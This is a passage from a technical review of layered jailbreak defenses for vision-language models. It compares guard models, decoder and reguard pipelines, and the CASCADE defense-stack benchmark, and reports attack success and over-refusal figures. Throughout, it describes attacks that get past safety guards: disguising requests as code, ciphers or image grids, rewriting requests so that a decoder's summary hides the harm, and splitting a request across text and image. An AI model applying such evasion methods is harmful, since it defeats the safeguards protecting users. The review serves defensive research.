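To find out which of the two steps caused the damage, Zhang and colleagues removed the decoder and kept the recover step, so each guard received the typed text and any transcription but no restatement.

| Guard, on Qwen2.5-VL | Ensemble ASR with decoder | Ensemble ASR without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 64% |
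| ThinkGuard | 81% | 68% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78% | 58% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 71% | 82% |

Llama Guard 3's ensemble ASR was 20 points lower without the decoder, about twice the drift between runs. It was 66 percent for the guard alone, 58 percent with the recover step and 78 percent with the decoder as well, so the decoder caused the deterioration. The results without the decoder come from a separate run for every guard except WildGuard, so the researchers treat the differences of 13 points for ThinkGuard and 11 for GuardReasoner-VL as indications only. GuardReasoner-VL's difference is probably more than noise, since its ensemble ASR with the decoder was 71, 70 and 70 percent in the three complete runs.

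GuardReasoner-VL might also need the decoder, because it can read images but has trouble with mathematical disguises. Requests written in set theory succeeded 43 percent of the time against the guard alone, but only 5 percent of the time with the decoder added. For WildGuard, gains and losses cancelled out. The decoder cut the success rate of set theory from 12 to 1 percent but raised that of the image grid from 5 to 31 percent. An ensemble figure can therefore stay the same even when the decoder has large effects on individual attacks.

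Adding the decoder raised Llama Guard 3's ensemble ASR from 66 to 78 percent because of requests disguised as computer code. The guard blocked 94 percent of these harmful requests in their original code form but only 21 percent after decoding, and the share that obtained a harmful answer through code rose from 2 to 49 percent. With the decoder in place, 18 of the 100 requests succeeded only when disguised as code. Without the code attack, the decoder would have lowered the ensemble ASR to 60 percent.

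As in the earlier CodeAttack example, the decoder described the program and left out the request inside it, which breaks its duty towards harmful requests. It made the same mistake with every guard, but the mistake did the most damage with Llama Guard 3 because that guard, unlike the others, had been good at blocking the original code. At least 73 of the 100 messages moved into the row of the earlier verdict table where the guard would flag *r* but passes *d*.

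Llama Guard 3 seems to have blocked harmful requests in code partly because they were in code, not only because it understood them. Zhang and colleagues gave the guards the same requests in plain text and inside the code template. Overall, the guards blocked 97 percent of the harmful requests in plain text but only 43 percent in code. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94 percent in both forms, but it also blocked 61 percent of harmless requests in code, compared with 10 percent of the same requests in plain text. The decoder removed the code template, so the guard could no longer rely on it.

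The researchers first believed that the decoder also removed a useful signal for WildGuard. They predicted that the guard's block rate on code would fall after decoding, and in an early measurement it fell from 38 to 28 percent. They then checked all their attacks against the original publications and found that their version of the code attack was faulty. With the corrected version, WildGuard blocked 28 percent of the raw code and 27 percent of the decoded text, so they retracted the explanation for this guard. WildGuard has little ability to recognize harmful code even without the decoder.

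Block rates cannot show why WildGuard passes so many of these messages. It may fail to decode them, or it may decode them and still classify the requests as safe. In contract terms, the guard's assumption about its input would not hold in the first case, while in the second the assumption would hold but the guard would break its guarantee. A decoder could help in either case, so an improvement after adding one would not show which explanation is correct.

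Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to tell the two apart by examining the internal activations of Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish harmful from harmless plain text using the guard's activations, then applied it to disguised versions of the prompts. If the probe still recognizes a harmful prompt but the guard passes it, the information was present in the guard but did not lead to a block.

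The researchers found clear cases of this for only one disguise, text with invisible characters between the letters. With that disguise, about 8 of 100 harmful prompts were such cases for one guard and 7 for the other. For real ciphers, the researchers could not determine with this method whether the guards had understood anything. Probe results can also easily mislead. For one guard, 17 of 19 kinds of disguise appeared measurable before the researchers controlled for prompt length, but only three remained after all their checks on the probe. Even a working probe shows only that the guard's activations contain the information, not that the guard could have used it for its verdict.

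A developer who learns that Llama Guard 3 handles raw code well might send typed messages directly to the guard and decode only the images. Zhang and colleagues calculated the effect of this rule from their stored results. With Llama Guard 3, the ensemble ASR would fall to 64 percent, from 78 percent with full decoding. With GuardReasoner-VL, it would be 84 percent, the same as with no decoder, because this guard needs the decoder for text.

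### How often the decoder preserved the request

Zhang and colleagues also directly measured how often the decoder restated requests faithfully. They gave a language model each original request and the decoder's restatement, and asked whether the two were the same specific request. The judge did not assess whether either was harmful. The table compares the share of requests that Qwen2.5-VL restated faithfully with WildGuard's block rates.

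| Disguise | Faithful restatements | Blocked by WildGuard alone | Blocked with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory | 44% | 54% | 92% |
| Formal logic | 18% | 29% | 83% |
| Classical Chinese | 27% | 20% | 46% |
| Base64 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Computer code | 4% | 28% | 27% |
| Image: numbered list | 78% | 0% | 80% |
| Image: flowchart | 55% | 0% | 67% |
| Image: pale text | 73% | 0% | 79% |
| Image: partly covered text | 66% | 0% | 76% |
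| Image: key phrase | 77% | 52% | 87% |
| Image: grid | 16% | 0% | 29% |

The guard often blocked requests that the decoder had restated unfaithfully. Only 18 percent of the restatements from formal logic preserved the request, yet WildGuard blocked 83 percent of them. Keeping a dangerous subject may be enough for the guard to block a restatement, even if the specific action is lost. Restatements from code lose the subject as well.

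The image grid fails for a different reason. The transcription contained on average about 61 percent of the request's content words, so the recover step had mostly succeeded. The decoder then had to compress a page of mostly harmless questions into one or two sentences, which left out the harmful ones. In a run that tested both arrangements, 5 percent of the grid attacks succeeded when WildGuard received the transcription and 26 percent when it received the decoded text.

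InternVL3 faithfully restated 83 percent of the image requests, compared with 61 percent for Qwen2.5-VL, but only 13 percent of the text requests, compared with 19 percent. Its better restatements of images helped the guards. On the six image disguises, the recover step and decoder raised WildGuard's block rate by 79 points with InternVL3 and 61 points with Qwen2.5-VL. In this pipeline, replacing the target model also replaces the decoder, and the new decoder may be better at one kind of disguise and worse at another.

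A decoder can be built from fixed tools instead of a language model. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) placed three such tools in front of Llama Guard: a Base64 decoder, a program that solves simple letter-shift ciphers, and a language detector connected to Google's translation service. A Base64 decoder returns the exact original text, which Qwen2.5-VL never did. The tools work only for disguises that someone has anticipated, but for those the requirement on the decoder is easy to meet and to check.

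The decoder raised the share of jailbreak prompts that Llama Guard blocked by 18.6 points, from 57.7 percent to about 76 percent. Zhang and colleagues found that a decoder harmed a guard of the same family, but they used a different decoder and different attacks, so the two results do not conflict. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the guard on jailbreak prompts, which raised the share to 91.7 percent without the decoder and 92.1 percent with it. The decoder therefore added only 0.4 points to the fine-tuned guard, which is an example of the milder kind of non-modularity.

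### A larger decoder and a different instruction

A more capable decoder might fix poor restatements. Zhang and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter decoder with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and left the transcription and the target model unchanged. They tested it with two guards, the reguard switched on, and nine of the eleven attacks. They left out the code attack, so the test cannot show whether a larger decoder would solve the worst problem.

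With GuardReasoner-VL, the share of requests that succeeded through at least one image disguise fell from 25 to 5 percent, almost entirely because the larger model handled the grid. But the share that succeeded through text rose from 14 to 25 percent. With WildGuard, the share fell from 7 to 3 percent on images and rose from 9 to 16 percent on text. Over all nine attacks, the ensemble ASR fell from 32 to 25 percent for GuardReasoner-VL and rose from 12 to 19 percent for WildGuard, but neither change was statistically significant.

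The larger model is probably the better decoder by most general measures, but its contract does not refine the smaller model's, so a developer cannot treat it as a safe replacement without testing it with the guard.

The wording of the instructions also affected the results. The researchers reworded the instructions for the recover step and decoder in two ways, without changing what they asked for. They tested all three versions with WildGuard on Qwen2.5-VL in a single batch, again with nine attacks. The ensemble ASR was 45 percent with the original wording, 28 percent with the second and 39 percent with the third.

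The 17-point difference between the first two wordings is much larger than the drift between runs. Of the requests whose outcome changed, the second wording blocked 20 and let 3 through. It improved the results on images and hardly changed those on text. It also made the guard stricter in general, raising the average block rate by 13 points for attacks and 23 points for harmless requests. With the third wording, WildGuard did worse than with the original on both counts, blocking slightly fewer attacks and 13 points more of the harmless requests.

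The guard's contract assumes that *d* arrives in wording the guard can classify reliably, and that assumption may not hold here. Each component includes its instructions, so a contract tested with one version of them may not hold for another. A developer who edits a sentence of the decoder's prompt has replaced the decoder, even if the model is the same.

### Attackers who know about the decoder

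The attacks so far were fixed in advance, but an attacker can also target the decoder. Zhang and colleagues exploited the decoder's need to summarize by having a language model rewrite each request so that a faithful summary would sound legitimate but a full answer would still contain the harmful details. With WildGuard behind the decoder on Qwen2.5-VL, a single rewrite succeeded for 7 of 100 requests. When the attacking model could observe each failure and try up to eight rewrites, it succeeded for 31 requests in one run and 38 in another.

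This attack tests whether one or two sentences can always state what makes a request harmful. Sometimes they can't, and then no decoder limited to that length can meet its contract. In the more successful run, the pipeline answered 94 of the 100 requests, but only 38 answers were harmful, because the attacker's rewriting had also often left out the dangerous details. It turned one request for slanted propaganda about the Korean War into a request for a balanced article on the war's origins.

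Another attack put the first 30 percent of a request in typed text and the rest in an image, so that neither part would look harmful by itself. It succeeded for 34 requests with no defense and for 28 with WildGuard alone. Adding the recover step and decoder to WildGuard reduced this to 5, because the pipeline joins the typed text and the transcription before passing them to the guard. The attack succeeded for 2 requests with GuardReasoner-VL alone, which receives both the text and the image, and for 4 when the recover step and decoder were added.

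## What a second screening gained and what it cost

Zhang and colleagues added the reguard so that the guard checked the recovered text *r* as well as the decoded text *d*. With this change, the ensemble ASR fell for all five guards on both target models, but over-refusal rose in all ten cases. The table compares the pipeline with and without the reguard, and both versions include the recover step and the decoder.

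| Target and guard | ASR without reguard | ASR with reguard | Over-refusal without reguard | Over-refusal with reguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, WildGuard | 68% | 43% | 62.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3Guard | 68% | 50% | 62.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, GuardReasoner-VL | 71% | 63% | 59.2% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, Llama Guard 3 | 78% | 49% | 33.2% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ThinkGuard | 81% | 58% | 47.2% | 61.8% |
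| InternVL3, WildGuard | 70% | 49% | 81.5% | 89.2% |
| InternVL3, Qwen3Guard | 76% | 55% | 84.0% | 91.0% |
| InternVL3, GuardReasoner-VL | 76% | 69% | 84.0% | 90.8% |
| InternVL3, Llama Guard 3 | 81% | 61% | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| InternVL3, ThinkGuard | 81% | 62% | 72.8% | 81.8% |

The fall in ensemble ASR is statistically significant after correction in eight of the ten pairs, and the two exceptions both involve GuardReasoner-VL. Eight of the ten increases in over-refusal are also significant after correction, so the evidence that over-refusal rose is about as strong as the evidence that ASR fell. ASR also fell in every pair in all three complete runs. The benefit may be a little smaller than the table suggests, because the faulty Chinese translations mentioned earlier could exaggerate it by up to six points. The Qwen2.5-VL figures with and without the reguard also come from different runs.

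Compared with the guard alone, the full pipeline lowered the ensemble ASR by 17 to 37 points, and all ten differences meet the corrected threshold. On Qwen2.5-VL, the ASR fell by 34 points and over-refusal rose by 35 with WildGuard, while the ASR fell by 17 points and over-refusal rose by less than 7 with Llama Guard 3. Although the decoder alone had made Llama Guard 3 less safe, this guard gained the most safety per extra refusal once the reguard was added.

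In every pair, between one and six requests succeeded only when the reguard was present. This does not contradict the earlier argument that an extra veto cannot let a harmful message through, because that argument compares two rules applied to the same texts and verdicts. Here, the decoder and the target model generated new text for each version, and their output varies slightly even with identical settings.

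### What the second reading restores

The reguard helps most when the decoder lost something that the guard can still recognize in *r*, either in the user's own wording or in an image transcription.

The clearest case is the image grid, where the decoder tends to leave out the harmful questions. On Qwen2.5-VL, the reguard raised WildGuard's block rate on grid attacks from 29 to 84 percent and reduced their success rate from 31 to 7 percent. Block rates for flowcharts, pale text and partly covered text started between 67 and 79 percent and rose to 98 percent.

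The second reading adds little if the guard judges *r* no better than *d*. For set theory, formal logic and classical Chinese, WildGuard's block rate changed by at most 3 points, because the guard is worse at judging the original form than the decoder's restatement. Computer code lies in between. WildGuard blocked 28 percent of the code attacks when it read the raw code, 27 percent when it read the decoded text and 45 percent when it read both, so more than half still got through. The combined rate is close to the 47 percent expected if the two readings missed messages independently (1 − 0.72 × 0.73), so they seem to have flagged largely different messages.

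Llama Guard 3 gained the most on Qwen2.5-VL because the reguard let it read the raw code again, and it blocks 94 percent of raw code. A developer could also restore the original wording by removing the decoder, but that worked less well. With WildGuard, the ensemble ASR was 66 percent when the guard read only *r*, 68 percent when it read only *d*, and 43 percent when a flag on either text was enough. For Llama Guard 3, the figures were 58, 78 and 49 percent, although the difference between 58 and 49 is small enough to be drift between runs. GuardReasoner-VL probably gained little because it does badly on *r*, with an ensemble ASR of 82 percent when it reads only that text.

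Running the same guard twice cannot help with a harmful request that the guard passes in both its original and decoded forms. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four guards on 647 requests, each written at three levels of bluntness. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94 percent of the bluntest versions but only 15 percent of the softest. It flagged 4 percent of the softest versions that the target model answered. These requests use no disguise, so a faithful decoder would give the reguard equally mild wording to screen.

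The original wording also explains the cost, because any false alarm that the decoder's milder restatement had prevented comes back.

### Blocking on either flag or on both

Zhang's group compared rules for combining the two verdicts. They ran two guards on Qwen2.5-VL with the most permissive rule, which blocks a message only if the guard flags both texts, and stored both verdicts for every message. The other rules block everything this one blocks and more, so the group already had every answer needed to calculate their results without running the models again.

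| Guard | Block only if both are flagged | Guard reads only *d* | Block if either is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 76% | 61% | 38% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 88% | 71% | 66% |

The inclusion argument already determines the order of these ensemble ASRs, and the experiment measures their sizes. When both flags were required, ASR was 15 points higher for WildGuard and 17 points higher for GuardReasoner-VL than with no reguard. These ASRs were roughly the same as those of each guard alone, which were 75 and 84 percent in a separate run.

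The permissive rule still refused 57 percent of harmless prompts with WildGuard and 51 percent with GuardReasoner-VL, about twice the undefended rate. WildGuard alone had refused about 49 percent of similar prompts, so a developer using it might do better to remove the decoder and reguard. The absolute figures can't be compared with those in the first table because this run used the faulty early versions of two attacks.

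### The trade-off between safety and over-refusal

Five guards, two targets and three versions of the pipeline (guard alone, with the decoder, and with both the decoder and the reguard) make 30 configurations. None combined an ensemble ASR of 40 percent or less with over-refusal below 70 percent. The ASR condition alone excludes all 30, because the lowest ASR was 43 percent. The researchers chose the 40 percent line to describe the gap they had observed. With a limit of 50 percent on both measures, only Llama Guard 3 with the reguard on Qwen2.5-VL qualifies, with an ASR of 49 percent and over-refusal of 35.5 percent.

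Configurations can also be compared without such limits by discarding any that another configuration beats on one measure and at least equals on the other. On Qwen2.5-VL, this leaves four of 16 configurations, counting the undefended model.

| Configuration on Qwen2.5-VL | Ensemble ASR | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 89% | 25.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 alone | 66% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 with decoder and reguard | 49% | 35.5% |
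| WildGuard with decoder and reguard | 43% | 83.3% |

The first two steps down this table add fairly little over-refusal. The last step lowers the ASR by 6 points and raises over-refusal by 48. The 6-point drop is uncertain, because the ASR in the three complete runs was 43, 46 and 51 percent with WildGuard and 49 percent every time with Llama Guard 3. When a more lenient model judged the same stored answers, the ASR was 47 percent with WildGuard and 63 percent with Llama Guard 3, so WildGuard's advantage could also be larger than 6 points. Under that judge, Llama Guard 3 would no longer meet the 50 percent limit.

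The over-refusal rates were measured on unusually difficult prompts. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones on similar subjects, and kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. Its hard subset contains only prompts that at least three leading models had refused.

Guards do much better on less selective samples. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied plain typed prompts in a related paper, *0%, 45%, or 99%*. Their figures imply that WildGuard blocked 78 percent of the hard harmless prompts but 13 percent of a set they describe as ordinary traffic. For Llama Guard 3, the corresponding rates were 10 and 1 percent. The pipeline with the reguard has results only for the hard prompts, so how often it would wrongly block ordinary users is unknown.

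Language models without guards show a similar trade-off. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between how many harmful and how many harmless prompts a model refused.

### Changing the threshold or decoding only images

The trade-off might be poor only because the guards use the wrong threshold. A guard normally returns a label, but its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" give a score, and a developer can choose the score at which the guard blocks. Zhang and colleagues tried every threshold for each guard working alone on Qwen2.5-VL. They did not need to query the target again, because an attack succeeds exactly when the guard lets it through and the undefended target's stored answer is harmful. The table gives the lowest ensemble ASR that each guard could reach under each of three limits on over-refusal.

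| Setting | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 | ThinkGuard | Qwen3Guard | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal threshold | 76% | 68% | 77% | 75% | 85% |
| Over-refusal up to 35% | 89% | 57% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Over-refusal up to 50% | 74% | 57% | 65% | 68% | 88% |
| Over-refusal up to 60% | 70% | 57% | 56% | 57% | 88% |

An entry of 89 percent means the guard met the limit only by blocking nothing. Only Llama Guard 3 had a normal threshold that was clearly a poor choice at low over-refusal. A better threshold lowered its attack success rate by 11 points and raised over-refusal from 29 to 31 percent.

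The researchers conclude that changing a guard's threshold moves it along the trade-off but does not remove the trade-off. The evidence supports this well for guards working alone, but they did not vary the threshold inside the full pipeline. In that pipeline, Llama Guard 3 with the reguard already does better than any guard in this table. A stricter setting might produce an over-refusal rate between its 35.5 percent and WildGuard's 83.3 percent. The earlier table has no entries in that range, perhaps only because each guard ran at one setting.

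Extending the earlier rule of decoding only images to the reguard also did worse than the full pipeline. It raised the ensemble ASR for every guard, from 43 to 65 percent for WildGuard and from 49 to 54 percent for Llama Guard 3. Over-refusal, measured on an earlier sample of prompts, fell only from 84 to 82 percent for WildGuard and stayed at 32 percent for Llama Guard 3. Most false alarms on typed prompts come from the original wording, which the guard reads in both setups.

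The opposite arrangement, which removes the decoder for images, blocks more attacks but also refuses more harmless images. With WildGuard and no reguard, the average success rate of five image disguises fell from 12 to 2.4 percent, but over-refusal on harmless images rose from 57 to 76 percent.

### Which refusals come from the guard

The fixed refusal sentence distinguishes the guard's refusals from the target's. The table shows the two separately for the pipeline with the decoder but without the reguard, on the earlier sample of harmless prompts.

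| Guard and target | Undefended target refuses | Guard blocks | Target refuses the rest | Total with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, Qwen2.5-VL | 26.5% | 54.0% | 10.0% | 64.0% |
| WildGuard, InternVL3 | 52.5% | 71.5% | 12.0% | 83.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, Qwen2.5-VL | 26.5% | 6.0% | 22.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, InternVL3 | 52.5% | 7.0% | 47.5% | 54.5% |

WildGuard blocks more harmless prompts in front of InternVL3 than in front of Qwen2.5-VL, but it adds less to the total refusal rate on harmless prompts (31 points compared with 37.5) because InternVL3 would have refused many of the same prompts anyway. A cautious target model can therefore hide many of a guard's false alarms. If the developer later switches to a more permissive target, those false alarms will add more to the total even if the guard hasn't changed.

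The same overlap affects how much credit a guard gets for stopping attacks. Zhang, Guan and colleagues placed WildGuard in front of two target models and counted how many of 100 harmful requests the guard and the target each refused. When the requests were disguised text, the guard blocked 28 to 30 and the target refused another 34 to 44, so the guard accounted for 41 to 45 percent of the refusals. It accounted for none when the requests were in an image.

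In a third test, the researchers let the guard read the undisguised request while the target received the disguised one. The guard then blocked 98 of the 100. No real defender has this advantage, but some test software accidentally grants it by storing the benchmark's original request in the field that the defense reads. This can greatly inflate published results. One measured benefit of ECSO, the image-description defense mentioned earlier, fell from 63 points to 3 when the defense received only what the attacker had sent.

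### Adding a defense that fails on different attacks

One addition, SemanticSmooth, improved safety without raising over-refusal. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) introduced this method, which rewrites a prompt several times and has the target model answer each version. In the configuration Zhang and colleagues tested, one model writes five summaries of the prompt, the target answers all five, and another model judges the answers. The system then returns an answer that agrees with the majority verdict.

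On its own, this defense lowered the ensemble ASR on Qwen2.5-VL only from 89 to 81 percent. Nearly all of that drop came from computer code, where the success rate fell from 59 to 2 percent. The defense did little against most image disguises because it rewrites only the typed text. The grid's success rate even rose from 34 to 51 percent. The decoder pipeline with WildGuard had almost the opposite pattern, with a success rate of 46 percent for code but single figures for most image disguises.

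Both defenses summarize the code and lose the hidden request in doing so. In the decoder pipeline, the guard reads the harmless summary, but the target receives the original program and can still complete it. SemanticSmooth gives the summary to the target itself, so the target has nothing harmful to reconstruct. Its unsuccessful answers discussed the Python program without producing the hidden content.

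The researchers had SemanticSmooth answer whatever passed WildGuard and the reguard. The ensemble ASR fell from 43 to 30 percent, lower than in any of the 30 configurations, while over-refusal stayed at about 84 percent. Without the reguard, adding SemanticSmooth lowered the ASR from 72 to 55 percent and left over-refusal at 64 percent. SemanticSmooth adds few refusals because it is lenient towards harmless prompts. Used alone on this target, it refused 24 percent of them, slightly fewer than the undefended model.

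Unlike the reguard, SemanticSmooth can turn a refusal into an answer, because it changes what the target receives. When it was added to the reguard, 24 requests stopped succeeding and 11 others began to succeed. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, and the researchers did not correct this figure for multiple comparisons. The result without SemanticSmooth also came from a separate run.

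The combination was tested on only one pair, WildGuard and Qwen2.5-VL. It may refuse more harmless prompts with other pairs, since SemanticSmooth alone refused 50 percent of them on InternVL3. The combination also requires five answers from the target, five summaries and five judgments for every message that passes the guard. These add to a pipeline that already makes about 2.2 times as many calls to the target as a guard alone.

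An earlier study, *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025), distinguishes defenses that make a model more cautious overall from those that help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Combining several defenses of the first kind made models safer but less helpful, while mixing the two kinds balanced safety and helpfulness better.

### How much depends on one attack

The statistical evidence for the reguard and against the decoder depends largely on the code attack. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis eleven times, leaving out a different attack each time. For each component, the table shows how many of the ten guard-target pairs had an improvement that met the corrected threshold.

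| Attack left out | Recover step and decoder | Reguard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 |
| Computer code | 9 | 2 |
| Image grid | 2 | 6 |
| Any one of the other nine | 0 or 1 | 7 or 8 |

Code was the only attack that clearly succeeded more often with the decoder added. Its success rate, averaged over the ten pairs, rose from 36 to 52 percent, then fell to 32 percent with the reguard. In the ensemble ASR, this rise hid the decoder pipeline's gains against other attacks, and much of the reguard's apparent improvement came from reversing it. A developer who expected no code attacks would therefore reach nearly the opposite conclusion about which component was useful.

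The researchers added four of the image attacks more than six weeks after building the decoder pipeline. On those four alone, the recover step and decoder significantly improved results in eight of ten pairs, and they did the same on the two older image attacks. Tuning to familiar attacks therefore does not explain the benefit, which seems to depend on whether an attack uses an image.

Zhang's group also ran the 30 configurations on 100 new HarmBench requests without changing any settings. The reguard again lowered the ensemble ASR in all ten pairs, by an average of 18.0 points, compared with 19.1 on the original requests. The average improvement from the recover step and decoder was 10.0 points, up from 5.3, so they look somewhat more useful than they did in the first results. None of the 32 comparisons between old and new requests showed a significant difference after correction. The replication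 left out SemanticSmooth and the threshold sweep and used the same eleven attacks, so the findings depend on the code as much as before.

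## Benchmarks of many defense combinations and their side effects

Zhang and colleagues studied variations of one pipeline. Luo and Han asked more broadly which defenses a developer should choose at each stage and how to combine them. Their benchmark, CASCADE, covers 19 attacks and 15 defenses, with the defenses spread over three stages: input guard, input modification and output guard. Every attack is a single typed message from someone who sees only the target model's answers.

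### How CASCADE narrowed the choice

Testing every attack against every defense would have been impractical, so Luo and Han narrowed down both the attacks and the defenses in four steps. They first ran the attacks without any defense on six models, from the small open model Vicuna to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, using 100 harmful requests. The number of tries per request depended on the type of attack: 5 for simple templates, 15 for optimized strings of characters, 36 for disguises and 80 for attacks in which another language model writes the prompts. A request counted as answered if any try succeeded, so more tries can greatly raise the success rate even without a jailbreak. On Vicuna, plain harmful requests succeeded 33 percent of the time with a single try, but 98 percent succeeded at least once when each was tried 80 times.

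Luo and Han kept five attacks:

- Adaptive combines a fixed template with an optimized string.
- DSN ("Don't Say No") adds a string optimized to prevent refusals.
- Refusal suppression tells the model not to use the usual phrases of refusal.
- SequentialBreak hides the request in a series of other prompts, such as a bank of questions.
- ReNeLLM has a language model rewrite the request and nest it inside another task.

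In the second step, they measured how each defense, alone or combined with others from its stage, affected answers to ordinary instructions. They used AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the answers with those of a reference model, and kept the four best configurations of each size. They then tested these against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two models on which the attacks usually succeed. Finally, they combined the preferred configurations across stages and measured quality and safety again.

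Their main safety measure is the percentage by which a defense lowers each attack's success rate, averaged over the set *A* of attacks and over the two models:

$$\text{average reduction} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{\text{ASR}_a - \text{ASR}'_a}{\text{ASR}_a},$$

where $\text{ASR}_a$ is the rate without the defense and $\text{ASR}'_a$ the rate with it.

### The recommended stacks

Luo and Han recommend a different stack for each of three priorities. If a stack has several guards at one stage, any one of them can block the message.

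| Priority | Input guards | Prompt change | Output guards | Average ASR reduction | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2, GPT-OSS-safeguard | Self-reminder | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Utility | Prompt Guard 2, GPT-OSS-safeguard | None | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Memory | Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard | None | None | 86.7% | −9.6% | −0.02 s |

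The self-reminder is text added to the prompt that tells the model to answer responsibly. The guards in the security stack have about 43 billion parameters in total, compared with 7 billion in the memory stack.

Luo and Han tested whether the recommendations apply to two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They used 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a collection of safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. Without a defense, neither model rejected any of the harmless prompts.

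| Target and stack | Average ASR reduction | Change in answer quality | Harmless prompts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, security | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, utility | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, memory | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, security | 96.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, utility | 96.1% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, memory | 84.8% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

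The stacks still work on these models, but the average reduction is a poor guide to how many harmful answers remain, because it gives every attack equal weight, however rarely the attack succeeds. On an undefended GPT-5.4-mini, Adaptive succeeded for 148 of the 200 requests and DSN for only 4. With the utility stack, DSN succeeded once, which counts as a reduction of just 75 percent. The five attacks succeeded 3 times against the utility stack and 44 times against the memory stack, although the stacks' average reductions differ by only two points.

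One result conflicts with the earlier argument that an extra veto cannot let a message through. The utility stack's input guards alone stopped every Adaptive attack on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, yet Adaptive succeeded for 3 percent of requests after Luo and Han added the output guards, so the two tests must have differed in some other way. The effect is small. Without this discrepancy and a similar one for refusal suppression, the stack's average reduction would be about 95.5 percent instead of 94.6.

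### Whether the reductions multiply

CASCADE reports results for output guards both alone and together, so we can use its tables to roughly test whether miss rates multiply, as they would if the guards failed independently. The predictions below are our own calculation, not Luo and Han's.

Llama Guard 3 alone lowered ASR by 67.0 percent and WildGuard alone by 70.8 percent, leaving on average 33.0 and 29.2 percent of the original success. If these fractions multiply, the two guards together would leave 9.6 percent, a reduction of 90.4 percent. Adding GuardReasoner, which alone lowered ASR by 67.2 percent, raises the predicted reduction to 96.8 percent.

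| Output guards | Measured reduction | Predicted from the averages | Predicted attack by attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 83.7% | 90.4% | 83.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner | 86.7% | 96.8% | 87.4% |

Multiplying the averages predicts that about 3 percent of the original attack success would remain with three guards, but 13 percent did. Most of this gap comes from SequentialBreak, which succeeded for 97 percent of requests against Llama Guard 3, at least 90 percent against GuardReasoner and at least 60 percent against WildGuard. The averages don't show this shared weakness because they also include attacks that each guard blocks easily. The last column multiplies the remaining shares separately for each attack and target model before averaging, and its predictions are within one percentage point of the measurements.

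However, the close match is partly a coincidence, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average. Against the first two guards, multiplication predicts that about 2 percent of DSN requests would succeed on Vicuna and 4 percent on GPT-3.5, but 7 and 11 percent did. For ReNeLLM, it predicts 16 and 15 percent, but only 11 and 9 percent succeeded.

Repeated tries may explain why some predictions are too high. A request counts against each guard if any of its tries gets past that guard, but it counts against the combination only if a single try gets past both. The figures therefore show only that a shared weakness can make predictions based on multiplying the guards' separate rates inaccurate. Determining whether two guards miss the same individual messages requires records for each input.

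### The order and company of prompt changes

The order of two changes to a prompt can affect the outcome, unlike the order of two vetoes. CASCADE tested the self-reminder together with in-context defense, which adds ten examples of refusals to the prompt. Applying the self-reminder first lowered the attack success rate by 21.9 percent and answer quality by 9.7 percent. Adding the examples first lowered them by 30.5 and 13.9 percent.

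About two thirds of the difference in safety comes from the Adaptive attack on GPT-3.5, which succeeded for 78 percent of requests in the first order and 22 percent in the second. On Vicuna, the same attack succeeded almost every time in both orders. Order can therefore matter a great deal, but this test doesn't establish that the second order is generally safer.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) takes the same view of a seven-layer stack in which two layers change what the model generates. It considers the same seven layers in a different order "a different system", to which earlier measurements do not apply.

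The self-reminder's value also depends on the other components. Alone, it lowered ASR by 18.1 percent. With Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard as output guards, the reduction was 83.7 percent with or without the self-reminder. When Luo and Han added it to the full utility stack, the reduction rose from 94.6 to 96.7 percent, but quality loss also rose, from 7.8 to 10.2 percent. SequentialBreak's success rate fell from 20 to 9 percent on Vicuna and from 16 to 6 percent on GPT-3.5, while ReNeLLM's rose from 4 to 7 percent on Vicuna and from 4 to 8 percent on GPT-3.5.

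These results expose a weakness in CASCADE's procedure, which chooses the best configurations at each stage before combining them. Luo and Han acknowledge that this procedure finds the best overall stack only if the stages are independent. An input modification may change how well an output guard works, and two configurations that perform poorly alone may work well together. They also chose the attacks by testing them on undefended models, so they may have discarded an attack that would have been especially effective against a particular defense.

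### Why CASCADE finds cheap safety

CASCADE's security stack stops nearly all attacks with a modest loss of quality. None of the 30 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested reached even 40 percent ensemble ASR, and most refused more than half of the harmless prompts. The two benchmarks differ in almost every way that could affect these results.

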